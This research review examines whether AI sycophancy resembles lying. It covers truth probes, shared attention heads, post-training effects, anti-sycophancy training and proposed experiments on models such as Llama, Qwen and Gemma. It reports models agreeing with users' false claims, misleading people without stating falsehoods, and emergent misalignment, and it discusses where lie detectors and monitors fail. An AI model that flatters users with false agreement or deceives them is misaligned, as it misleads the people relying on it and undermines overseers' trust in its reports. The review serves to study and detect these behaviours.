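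The model also has to commit to the false answer. In Aamir and Bin Adil's data, Llama-3.2-1B withdrew a right answer without giving another in 8.2% of cases, compared with 1.4% for Qwen. Withdrawing an answer may be a mistake, but it asserts nothing false, so counting these cases as sycophancy would weaken any resemblance to lying.

The fair comparison between sycophancy and instructed lying depends on the kind of pressure the user applies. A user who suggests a specific wrong answer, such as Sydney, is comparable to an instruction that supplies the lie, while a user who only asks "Are you sure?" is closer to an instruction that lets the model choose the falsehood. The most effective kind of pressure also differs between models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, "Are you sure?" changed 49.7% of right answers and an emotional appeal changed 37.7%. In Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 37.8% and 52.4%. A signature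 found with one kind of pressure in one model may not carry over to other kinds of pressure or other models.

Vennemeyer and colleagues' four cases could be used to test whether factual sycophancy has a signature beyond falsehood. A probe trained only on true and false statements should score sycophantic agreement and incorrect disagreement alike, because both replies are false. If it does, researchers can remove whatever distinguishes agreement from disagreement in true replies, then check whether a second probe still separates the two false ones. If the second probe succeeds, sycophancy has an additional signature. If it fails, the model represents sycophantic agreement like any other false answer that happens to match the user's.

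## How does post-training change the link between sycophancy and lying?

Nearly all the models in these comparisons are chat models. A developer first trains a *base model* to predict text, then turns it into an assistant through further training, called *post-training*. This usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example conversations. Preference training then favours the kinds of reply that people or other models preferred. Ying and colleagues found that post-training moves the model's internal representation of sycophancy away from those of other falsehoods. Pandey found that the attention heads shared by sycophancy and lying survive changes in post-training.

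### Base and chat versions of the same model

Ying and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of three Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements and tested them on sycophantic answers. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. Probes trained on sycophantic answers also transferred better to the statements in the base models, and the weighted cosine between the probes was higher there.

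Even a probe with an AUROC of 0.74 is too weak for a monitor. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, such a probe catches about 8% of sycophantic answers at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 2% to 3% in the chat models.

The result also depends on how the researchers fitted the probes. In Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the gap between base and chat models appeared only under stronger regularisation. Weakly regularised probes may fit quirks of their training statements, which could hide a real difference. Still, the evidence for the gap would be stronger if it appeared under both settings.

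### Does the shift explain why chat models give in?

Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. If a model represents agreeing with a user's mistake as different from stating a falsehood, it may not apply what it has learned about honesty when a user is wrong. They rely on earlier studies for the premise that chat models are more sycophantic, and the only sycophancy rate they report themselves is 8.5%, for the 70-billion-parameter chat model.

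Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested that premise in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three families of open models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. For facts, they asked mathematical and medical questions and measured how often the model changed a right answer to a wrong one when a user argued for a wrong one. For opinions, they measured how often the model sided with the view in the user's biography, so 50% is neutral.

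| Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B, facts | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B, facts | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B, facts | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| SmolLM3 3B, opinions | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B, opinions | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B, opinions | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

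The premise holds for opinions, but all three final models gave in less on facts than their base models did, and Ying and colleagues' sycophantic answers are about facts. Tülu 3 starts from Llama-3.1-8B, one of the base models in which their probes reached 0.74. Its post-training differs from Meta's, but if Meta's had a similar effect, the geometric shift came with a drop in the kind of sycophancy it is supposed to explain.

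However, the base models' rates on facts may be too high. A base model has no chat format, so Yang and colleagues gave it a transcript ending in "Revised Answer:", which encourages a changed answer even without deference to the user. A weak model may also answer correctly once and wrongly the next time by chance, and their test has no condition in which the user simply asks again. The rate also didn't fall steadily. A version of SmolLM3 between the base model and instruction tuning gave in only 24.5% of the time, and instruction tuning more than doubled that rate.

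The same study suggests that preference training may not be the main source of the shift. Across the two tests above and a third on social advice, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Instruction tuning had usually already produced most of the final level. Ying and colleagues compared only base models and finished chat models, so they can't tell which stage shifted the sycophantic answers.

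Researchers could test whether the shift explains sycophancy by running the truth probes on each released version of these models. If the probes' AUROC on sycophantic answers fell at a stage where factual sycophancy also fell, the shift would be a poor explanation. If it fell at a stage where factual sycophancy rose, the explanation would be more plausible, but researchers would still need to reverse the shift and see whether sycophancy decreased. So far the evidence shows only that the shift accompanies post-training.

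### The Llama refresh

Meta's Llama-3.3-70B updates Llama-3.1-70B with new post-training on the same base weights. Pandey treats the pair as a natural experiment. Agreement with mistaken users fell from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one. In the older model, 57 of the 72 top attention heads for a user's mistake were also among the top 72 for false statements. In the newer model, 51 were.

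The sycophancy direction also had more influence in the newer model. When Pandey removed it from the residual stream, agreement rose to 49.5% in Llama-3.1-70B and 30.5% in Llama-3.3-70B. This multiplied the odds of agreement by about 1.5 in the older model and 12 in the newer one. Pandey concludes that the refresh weakened the route to agreement, while the model's detection of mistakes stayed intact but became easier to disrupt. That can't be the whole change, because the newer model agreed less often than the older one even after this removal.

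It makes sense that the shared heads persist. A model that corrects 96.5% of mistaken users must be able to detect their mistakes, so it should still have heads that respond to mistakes. Each count comes from comparing two rankings within one model, so the 51 heads may not be the same ones as the 57.

Only one measurement covers instructed lying in both models. When Pandey restored activations one connection at a time, connections from the shared heads recovered 3.6 times as much of the difference between lying and honest prompts as connections from other heads did in Llama-3.1-70B, and 6 times as much in Llama-3.3-70B. The 95% confidence intervals (1.9 to 6.7 and 3.4 to 10) overlap, so the ratio may not have changed.

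The overlap was also stable when sycophancy rose. Pandey reports that sycophancy was 3.6 times higher in Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral-7B with further preference training, than in Mistral-7B itself. The correlation between the head rankings for a user's mistake and a false statement was 0.846 in Mistral-7B and 0.848 in Zephyr-7B.

In one base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, sycophancy and lying shared 7 of their top 15 heads. Pandey concludes that post-training strengthens an existing structure, but the overlap was 10.5 times chance in the base model and 10.2 times chance in the chat version, which doesn't show any strengthening.

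### Training against sycophancy, with a placebo

A refresh changes many things at once, so Pandey also trained two chat models specifically to stop giving in. The training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The 1,000 pairs came from trivia questions. The preferred reply corrected the user's mistake when the user was wrong and agreed when the user was right. Without the pairs where the user was right, a model could succeed by always disagreeing.

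Pandey's placebo used the same prompts and amount of training but randomly swapped the preferred and rejected replies, so there was nothing consistent to learn. The AUROC columns show how well a probe trained on sycophancy prompts separated true statements from false ones.

| Model | Agreement before | Agreement after | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 2% | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
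| Gemma-2-2B | 52% | 28% | 0.674 | 0.648 | 0.676 |

After post-training, agreement with mistaken users fell by 93% in Mistral and 46% in Gemma, while probe transfer barely changed. The fall in Gemma is less certain because the held-out test used only 50 questions, and in the experiment on disabling heads the same model had agreed with 28% of mistaken users before any training. Gemma's AUROC was also low to begin with, so Mistral is the better test of whether transfer survives.

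Pandey decided in advance to treat any change in AUROC smaller than 0.05 as no change. Both changes were smaller than that, and the confidence intervals overlapped, but overlap is weak evidence that nothing changed. In Pandey's main probe experiment, Gemma's interval extended 0.06 either side of its AUROC, which is more than the 0.05 margin. A stricter test would require the whole confidence interval for the change itself to lie within 0.05 of zero.

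Training may also have had little effect on the probe because the probe detects whether the user is wrong, and a model trained to correct users still has to make this distinction. The experiment therefore shows that the model still detects users' mistakes after training, but it doesn't show how the model represents the few sycophantic replies that remain.

Pandey also argues that the training tied sycophancy and falsehood more closely together. Before training, removing the sycophancy direction from Mistral increased the model's response to false statements by 11%, but after training it reduced that response by 18%. Removing the falsehood direction reduced sycophancy by 14% before training and by 22% after. The effects after training were larger in Gemma, at 54% and 42%, but Pandey did not measure a comparable baseline, so the evidence of closer ties comes only from Mistral.

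### How both findings can hold

Part of the explanation is that a head can keep its rank while the direction of its output changes. Suppose that activations have only two numbers, and that a head writes (1, 0) when a statement is false. When a user is wrong, it writes (0.8, 0.6) in the base model and (0.2, 0.98) in the chat model. Pandey's score measures length, which is about 1 for both vectors, so the score barely changes. But a truth probe that reads the first number gets a signal of 0.8 in the base model and only 0.2 in the chat model, so it mostly stops working.

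Nobody has shown that this happened in Llama. Pandey measured how closely the heads' output directions align in six models, but not before and after post-training. The example also can't explain the DPO experiment, where the probe depends on direction and its transfer hardly changed.

The amount of training also matters. Ying and colleagues compared models before and after all of post-training, while Pandey used DPO to slightly adjust some attention weights in finished chat models. If the shift happens early in post-training, Pandey's models had already gone through it before the experiment began. The two studies also used different kinds of examples, which may be why both results hold within a single model, Llama-3.3-70B.

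### What happens in a model trained to stop giving in?

If models are sycophantic because they separate sycophantic answers from other falsehoods internally, training that removes the sycophancy should reduce the separation, and truth probes should do better on any sycophantic answers that remain. On Pandey's account, training changes only how the model's detection of mistakes affects its reply, and leaves the detection itself unchanged. Pandey warns that a prompt that reopens the route to agreement could then bring the sycophancy back.

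*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), by Fel, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, provides further evidence that training can change which of its representations a model uses without removing the others. They studied the preference-training stage of OLMo 3, during which sycophancy rises. In their sycophancy test, a user rejects the model's answer to a multiple-choice question and demands that it acknowledge the mistake. Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points at the same stage with their own test, so the size of the effect depends on how the user pushes back.

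Less than 1% of the training pairs looked sycophantic to a judge model, and filtering the data barely helped. Fel and colleagues instead found a sycophancy direction v in the model's activations z and added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = λ · E[(∇s(z) · v)² (z · v)²].

Here, s is how strongly the model favours the preferred reply, and ∇s(z) · v is how much s would change if the activations moved along v. The penalty is large when sycophancy is present in the activations and the model's preference depends on it, and λ sets the penalty's strength. With the penalty, sycophancy stayed where it was before preference training, and the model kept nearly all the gains in ability. The method worked on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

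Sycophancy also remained readable in the activations, where a newly fitted probe detected it perfectly throughout training. The AUROC of the original direction, however, fell from 0.981 to 0.931. If the scores are normally distributed, its hit rate at a 1% false-alarm rate would fall from about 73% to 41%, so a developer who trains against sycophancy should refit the monitor afterwards. These results show that a representation of sycophancy can outlast the behaviour. They don't show that its link to lying also lasts, because they concern a direction for sycophancy, not for truth.

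The Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B chat models would allow a direct test because they have the same base weights, but Llama-3.1-70B gives in about ten times as often on Pandey's prompts. Researchers could run Ying and colleagues' truth probes on sycophantic answers from both. If separation drives sycophancy, the probes should score clearly lower on Llama-3.1-70B than the 0.62 they reached on Llama-3.3-70B. If the scores are about the same, the tenfold fall in sycophancy must have come from something else.

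## What would shared or separate signatures show about what the model believes?

Post-training can sharply reduce how often a model gives in to mistaken users while leaving much of what researchers measure in its activations unchanged. A signature in the activations therefore doesn't explain the behaviour by itself. Researchers also need to know what each interpretation of sycophancy predicts, and whether their tools could produce the same result for some other reason.

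### What each reading predicts

Suppose a model always answers Canberra when someone asks it plainly for Australia's capital, but agrees with a user who says the capital is Sydney. In the table, "error signal" means whatever in the activations marks the user's claim as wrong.

| Test | Knowing falsehood | Belief revision | Indifference to truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probe on "It's Sydney" | Rates it false | Rates it true, or less false than before the user spoke | Could go either way, and the score doesn't predict whether the model agrees |
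| Instructed-lie detector | Flags it, if the detector responds to something that all lies share | Doesn't flag it | Doesn't flag it, unless the detector responds to any falsehood |
| Original answer, Canberra | Survives and can still affect the reply | Weakens or disappears | May survive, but has no effect on the reply |
| Silencing the error signal | Changes how often the model agrees with mistaken users | Makes the model agree with them more often | Changes nothing |

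None of these tests is enough alone. A truth probe can distinguish knowing falsehood from belief revision, but an indifferent model might also represent Sydney as the wrong answer, as a lying model would. Silencing the error signal can reveal indifference, but it would also increase agreement in a model that weighs the user's word against its own answer. The silencing test also works only on agreement rates across many conversations, because silencing the signal can't increase agreement in a conversation where the model already agreed.

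The table also assumes that each tool measures what its name suggests.

### Detectors that flag sycophancy

A detector trained on instructed lies might flag sycophantic replies only because they are false or because of the role the model is playing. Several probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested relied on the role. An agreeable assistant is a role of sorts, so a flag might show only that the model is playing it.

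The meaning of a flag also depends on how the researchers define a lie. When a model playing a flat-earther says the Earth is flat, von Klinski and colleagues count the claim as a lie even though it fits the character, because the user receives the same false content whatever the model's reason. By that definition, agreeing that the capital is Sydney is a lie on all three readings. A detector that used this definition could be a good monitor, but its flags wouldn't show whether the user had changed the model's view.

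Honest mistakes would be a useful control. If a model tells everyone who asks that the capital of Turkey is Istanbul, its answer is false but isn't a lie. A detector that flags instructed lies and sycophantic answers but not these mistakes would be much better evidence that the model knows those answers are false than a detector that flags every false answer.

### Detectors that stay silent

A lie detector that doesn't flag sycophantic answers may have learned to recognise an instruction to lie, which sycophantic conversations don't contain. It may also be reading the wrong layer. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained truth probes on plain text and tested them on statements in chat format. In Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56 of 80, but no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. Ying and colleagues trained their probes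 on chat-format text, so this result doesn't directly explain why those probes failed on sycophantic answers, but it does show that a result from a single layer can be misleading.

Truth probes also have nothing to detect when a model misleads someone without saying anything false. If a user asks it to confirm that Australia's capital is Sydney, a model could reply that Sydney is the Australian city most people think of first. Even a perfect truth probe could miss this reply, though it left the user believing that Sydney is the capital. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open models and found that some of them reliably deceived this way. Liang and colleagues found that training on human preferences made models do this more often, and more harmfully.

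### Shared heads and surviving answers

Attention heads that respond to both a user's mistake and an instruction to lie may be used whenever the model judges a claim, as Pandey's control with movie reviews suggests. A model has to recognise a wrong answer to correct it, mark it in a quiz or lie about it. Shared heads therefore show that the model can recognise mistakes, which is compatible with all three readings. Separate heads aren't strong evidence for separate beliefs either, because different heads can write the same information.

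An answer that survives inside the model may be a trace that no longer affects the reply. In Gemma-4-E4B, Ni and Zou could read the premise behind an abandoned answer, but strengthening that premise did not bring the answer back. A model that revised its belief would also keep a trace of the old answer. If its confidence that Canberra is Australia's capital falls from 99% to 40%, it gives a different answer but still represents Canberra as a serious possibility.

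### Is the model indifferent to the truth?

*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues for indifference on the grounds that training on human preferences rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone but not truth, so nothing pushes the model towards true answers. Such a model would aim to satisfy its audience and be indifferent to whether it is right. Buchan found models that agree with both sides on matters of taste, and they fit this description well.

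The argument is weaker for facts. People who rate answers can often tell when one is wrong, and they may mark it down. A system can also track the truth because doing so helps with some other goal. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) makes this point against the claim that a model can't have beliefs because it only predicts text. Natural selection favored reproduction, but people still track the truth about many things because it is useful. Similarly, a model rewarded for something other than truth may still track the truth to earn that reward.

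Pandey's experiment on Gemma-2-2B is more direct evidence. Zeroing the shared heads raised agreement with mistaken users from 28% to 81%, so the model's agreement depended on the error signal those heads carry. For at least 53 of every 100 mistaken users, these heads had kept the model from agreeing.

We can put this on the scale that Liang and colleagues use, where 0 is a speaker whose claims follow the truth and 1 is one whose claims float free of it. Let a be the model's rate of agreement with users who are right, b its rate with users who are wrong, and m the average of the two. If half the users are right, the correlation between the user being right and the model agreeing is

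r = (a − b) / (2√(m(1 − m))).

Assume that a is 95% throughout. Before the intervention, b is 28%, so r is 0.69 and the index, 1 − |r|, is 0.31. Afterwards b is 81%, r is 0.22 and the index is 0.78. The intervention makes Gemma largely indifferent, so it can't have been largely indifferent before. (This calculation uses the actual truth where the original index uses the model's own probability.)

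However, we can learn little from the experiment about the 28% of cases where Gemma gave in without any intervention. The error signal may have been present and overridden, or too weak to affect the answer. A better test for these cases would be to strengthen the signal and see whether the model goes back to answering "Canberra".

Qwen3-8B is harder to interpret. It agreed with every mistaken user. If it also agreed with every user who was right, its agreement carried no information about the truth, as we would expect from an indifferent model. But zeroing its shared heads cut its agreement by 61 points, so those heads affected the answer.

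This may be because zeroing removes everything a head writes, including any constant push towards "yes". Pandey also tried replacing the heads' output with its average and removing the sycophancy direction, which mainly take away information about whether the user is right. Agreement stayed at 100% both times, which fits indifference but also the other readings, because the rate couldn't rise any further. The model did show some sign of depending slightly on the signal. When Pandey gave the heads the output they had produced for a user who was right, the model's preference between agreeing and disagreeing shifted by 0.31 logits, compared with 3.73 in Llama-3.3-70B.

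Measuring agreement with users who are right and users who are wrong after zeroing the heads would help distinguish indifference from lying. If Qwen3-8B agreed much less with both, the heads were pushing it towards agreement whatever the facts, and indifference would be a good description. If it agreed less only with users who were wrong, it had been using its recognition of their mistake to produce agreement, which would be closer to lying. The two models may need different explanations.

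### Can a probe detect a belief?

All of this assumes that a probe's score reveals what the model takes to be true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) challenged this assumption in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* by rebuilding another team's truth probes on a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The probes classified statements about science with 81% to 83% accuracy, but their accuracy fell to 37% to 41% on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original science statements and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated statements to only 53% to 60%.

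Later probes handle negation better, but the objection applies beyond negation. Researchers can train a probe only on statements whose truth is settled, and for those statements many other properties coincide with truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list several, including being both true and socially acceptable to assert, and being believed by a particular person. Both could matter for sycophancy. Contradicting a user may be less socially acceptable than agreeing, and a probe that tracks a particular person's beliefs could respond to the user's opinion instead of the model's.

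A probe can be accurate without revealing a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster makes excellent predictions by reversing everything the uncle says, but the reversed predictions aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he trades on his original ones. Similarly, a probe might correctly classify "It's Sydney" as false from the model's activations, even though the model never draws that conclusion.

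In their later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein set out four requirements for treating a representation as a belief, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** The representation is mostly right about things the model should know. Truth probes do well here on simple facts.
- **Coherence.** It survives rephrasing, reverses under negation and works for combinations of statements. Early probes failed at this.
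- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading it works across subjects. Ying and colleagues' AUROC of about 0.55 on sycophantic answers counts against this, although a better method might still find a common direction.
- **Use.** The model relies on it when producing its output. Marks and Tegmark's steering experiments are evidence of use, but in Ying and colleagues' experiments, steering along the general truth direction slightly hurt the model's answers.

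A model can meet the use requirement without being honest. As Herrmann and Levinstein note, a model trying to deceive also does better with more true beliefs, so a model that knowingly tells a user that the capital is Sydney can still meet it. An indifferent model does not, at least for that reply. If it represents Sydney as wrong but this has no effect on anything it does, there is little reason to call the representation a belief.

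*Are language models rational?* (2024) grants that models represent the world but asks whether those representations are beliefs. A belief is defective if it isn't true, but other representations have other standards. If a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a prediction that an agreeable assistant will also say Sydney is correct if the assistant does so, even though the capital is Canberra. When a probe's score moves towards the user's answer, the model may have changed only its prediction about the conversation, not its view of Australia's capital.

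Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should change within a conversation. For people, the standard Bayesian rule is

P₁(A) = P₀(A | E),

which means that the new probability of A is the old probability of A given the evidence E. Here E is the fact that this user says Sydney, which may be weak evidence that the capital is Sydney. Two results from Shapira and colleagues fit the idea that models treat claims as evidence. Models often shifted towards an asserted answer even when nobody presented it as the user's own belief, and when a seemingly reliable source contradicted the user in the same prompt, they sided with the source more often. That makes a desire to please the user a less likely explanation. But these results concern the models' answers, and a model could repeat a source's claim without coming to represent it as true.

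### Disagreement without lying

Even a good truth probe can disagree with a model that isn't lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with the answers of GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two small models without chat training. In the paper's example, a model asked whether Sting is a police officer gives "yes" a probability of 0.70, while the probe gives a probability of 0.9 that "yes" is incorrect.

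They sorted disagreements between the probe and the model by how confident each was. In *confabulation*, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. In *heterogeneity*, the probe and the model do better on different questions. They used *deception* only for cases where the probe is confidently right and the model is confidently wrong, and added that even these cases don't show that the model intends to mislead.

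In most of the disagreements, the probe, the model's answer or both were uncertain, and only one of the three sets of questions produced many cases of "deception". The probes were more accurate than the models' answers (71.0% against 50.4% for GPT-J in one set), but Liu and colleagues attributed much of the probes' advantage to better-calibrated confidence. Combining the probe with the model's own answer was often more accurate than either alone, so the probe hadn't captured everything the model knew.

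These proportions may not hold for today's much larger models, but the distinction still matters. If a probe gives a 55% chance that "It's Sydney" is false, the model's agreement is hardly a lie. AUROC doesn't show this, because it depends only on the order of the scores. A probe could rank every sycophantic reply above every honest one while giving all of them probabilities near 50%.

### Do role-playing models believe what they say?

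Researchers can use role-play to investigate whether a model accepts the false things it fluently says. Sturgeon and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin. For each, they wrote false statements that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. They scored the statements with truth probes, on a scale where 0 is the average for ordinary false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

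They also tested the model's commitment to a false claim that they had inserted as its own statement. In one test, they challenged the claim ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") and recorded whether the model stood by it. In another, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

The researchers compared light training on examples of the character's speech with a deeper method called *open character training*. They also studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of harmful example, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general.

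| Training | Change in truth score | Stands by false claims | Reasons from false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the character's speech | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open character training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The emergent misalignment row shows the change for statements that deny or excuse historical atrocities, while the other rows concern the characters' beliefs.

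Lightly trained models spoke convincingly as their characters but gave up the false claims easily, often while staying in character. Prompting the model to be Darwin also barely changed its truth scores. A model can therefore adopt a view in conversation without representing it as true. Deeper training can change the representation too, so the same behavior can reflect different degrees of belief.

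A model that agrees about Sydney might be role-playing in this sense, as an assistant who never contradicts anyone. But a user who gives an opinion hasn't asked the model to play a role, so the comparison is only suggestive. Von Klinski and colleagues also point out that the probes scored statements in the user's turn, which leaves it unclear whether the model would have made them itself.

The challenge test doesn't transfer well to sycophancy, because a model that gave in to one user may give in to the challenge as well. The reasoning test is more promising. After the model agrees that the capital is Sydney, the user could ask which city to fly to for a tour of the national parliament. A model that now represents Sydney as the capital should answer Sydney, so an answer of Canberra would suggest that the agreement was shallow.

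### How defenders of probes reply

Defenders of probes can reply that confounders are an engineering problem. For example, von Klinski and colleagues stopped their probe from scoring obedience as honesty by choosing better training examples, and the choice of examples mattered more than their number. A probe that Cundy and Gleave trained on 129,776 replies scored only 0.032 on the obedience test.

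This deals well with any one confounder, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that researchers can't remove every confounder while still labelling every statement correctly.

Ying and colleagues argue that probes fail to transfer because their training data is narrow, not because models lack a general representation of truth. If so, failed transfer is weak evidence against such a representation, but this doesn't show that a direction found by training on all kinds of data represents a belief.

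Others use "belief" more modestly. Sturgeon and colleagues use it as shorthand for what probe scores and behavior show together, in the spirit of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we can attribute beliefs to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Their two kinds of evidence agree to some extent. After light character training, the model stood by about 7% of claims whose truth score was one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. The correlation was weak (0.21) but positive for 14 of the 15 characters. For sycophancy, nobody has yet shown that a probe's score predicts what a model will do after agreeing with a user.

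A detector that reliably flags false agreement is useful for monitoring, whatever internal signal it relies on. But deciding between the three interpretations requires confident claims about what models believe, and Cooney and colleagues concluded that current lie detectors can't support such claims.

### One experiment that could separate the readings

An experiment could add five controls to the design described earlier, which applies one balanced lie detector to identical replies to users who are right and users who are wrong.

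*THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines sycophancy as a change of answer caused by the user's stated belief, not as agreement itself. It independently varies whether the prompt states the user's belief and whether the answer matches that belief. The same false answer appears with and without the stated belief, so researchers can separate the effect of the belief from the effect of the answer.

**The source of the claim.** The prompt would attribute "Sydney" to the user, to an encyclopedia or to a random draw from a list of cities. A model that revises its beliefs sensibly should move most for the encyclopedia and not at all for the random draw. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) offers a way to score this. A model is pressure-independent if

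π(answer | P, C, Q) = π(answer | no pressure, C, Q),

where π is the probability of an answer, P is an assertion of authority, C is the background information and Q is the question. It must also respond to real evidence in C, since a model that ignored everything would pass the first test. However, an expert's opinion can be evidence, so a Bayesian model could fail the test of pressure independence without being sycophantic.

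The earlier design already includes lies told on instruction and while playing a role. Researchers would add questions that the model gets wrong even when asked plainly, to see how the detector responds to honest mistakes.

After each reply, the user would ask a follow-up question that depends on the fact, such as where to find the national parliament. Researchers would score the answer without telling the model that it was a test.

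Researchers would test both silencing and strengthening the error signal, and report separately how often the model agrees with users who are right and with users who are wrong. As a comparison, they would add random directions of the same size.

The best explanation would be that the model knowingly said something false if the detector scored its sycophantic replies like its lies, its later answer reverted to Canberra, and strengthening the error signal made it correct the user. Belief revision would fit better if the replies scored like honest mistakes, the later answer relied on Sydney, and better sources moved the model further. If the model were indifferent to the truth, strengthening the signal would have no more effect than adding a random direction, even if a probe could still detect that Sydney was wrong.

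One model could show all of these patterns on different questions, so the researchers should report results separately for each level of confidence in the plain answers. With 100 sycophantic replies, the share that return to Canberra has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. The difference between the error signal and a random direction would have a standard error of at most about 7 points, so an effect of 20 points would be clear.
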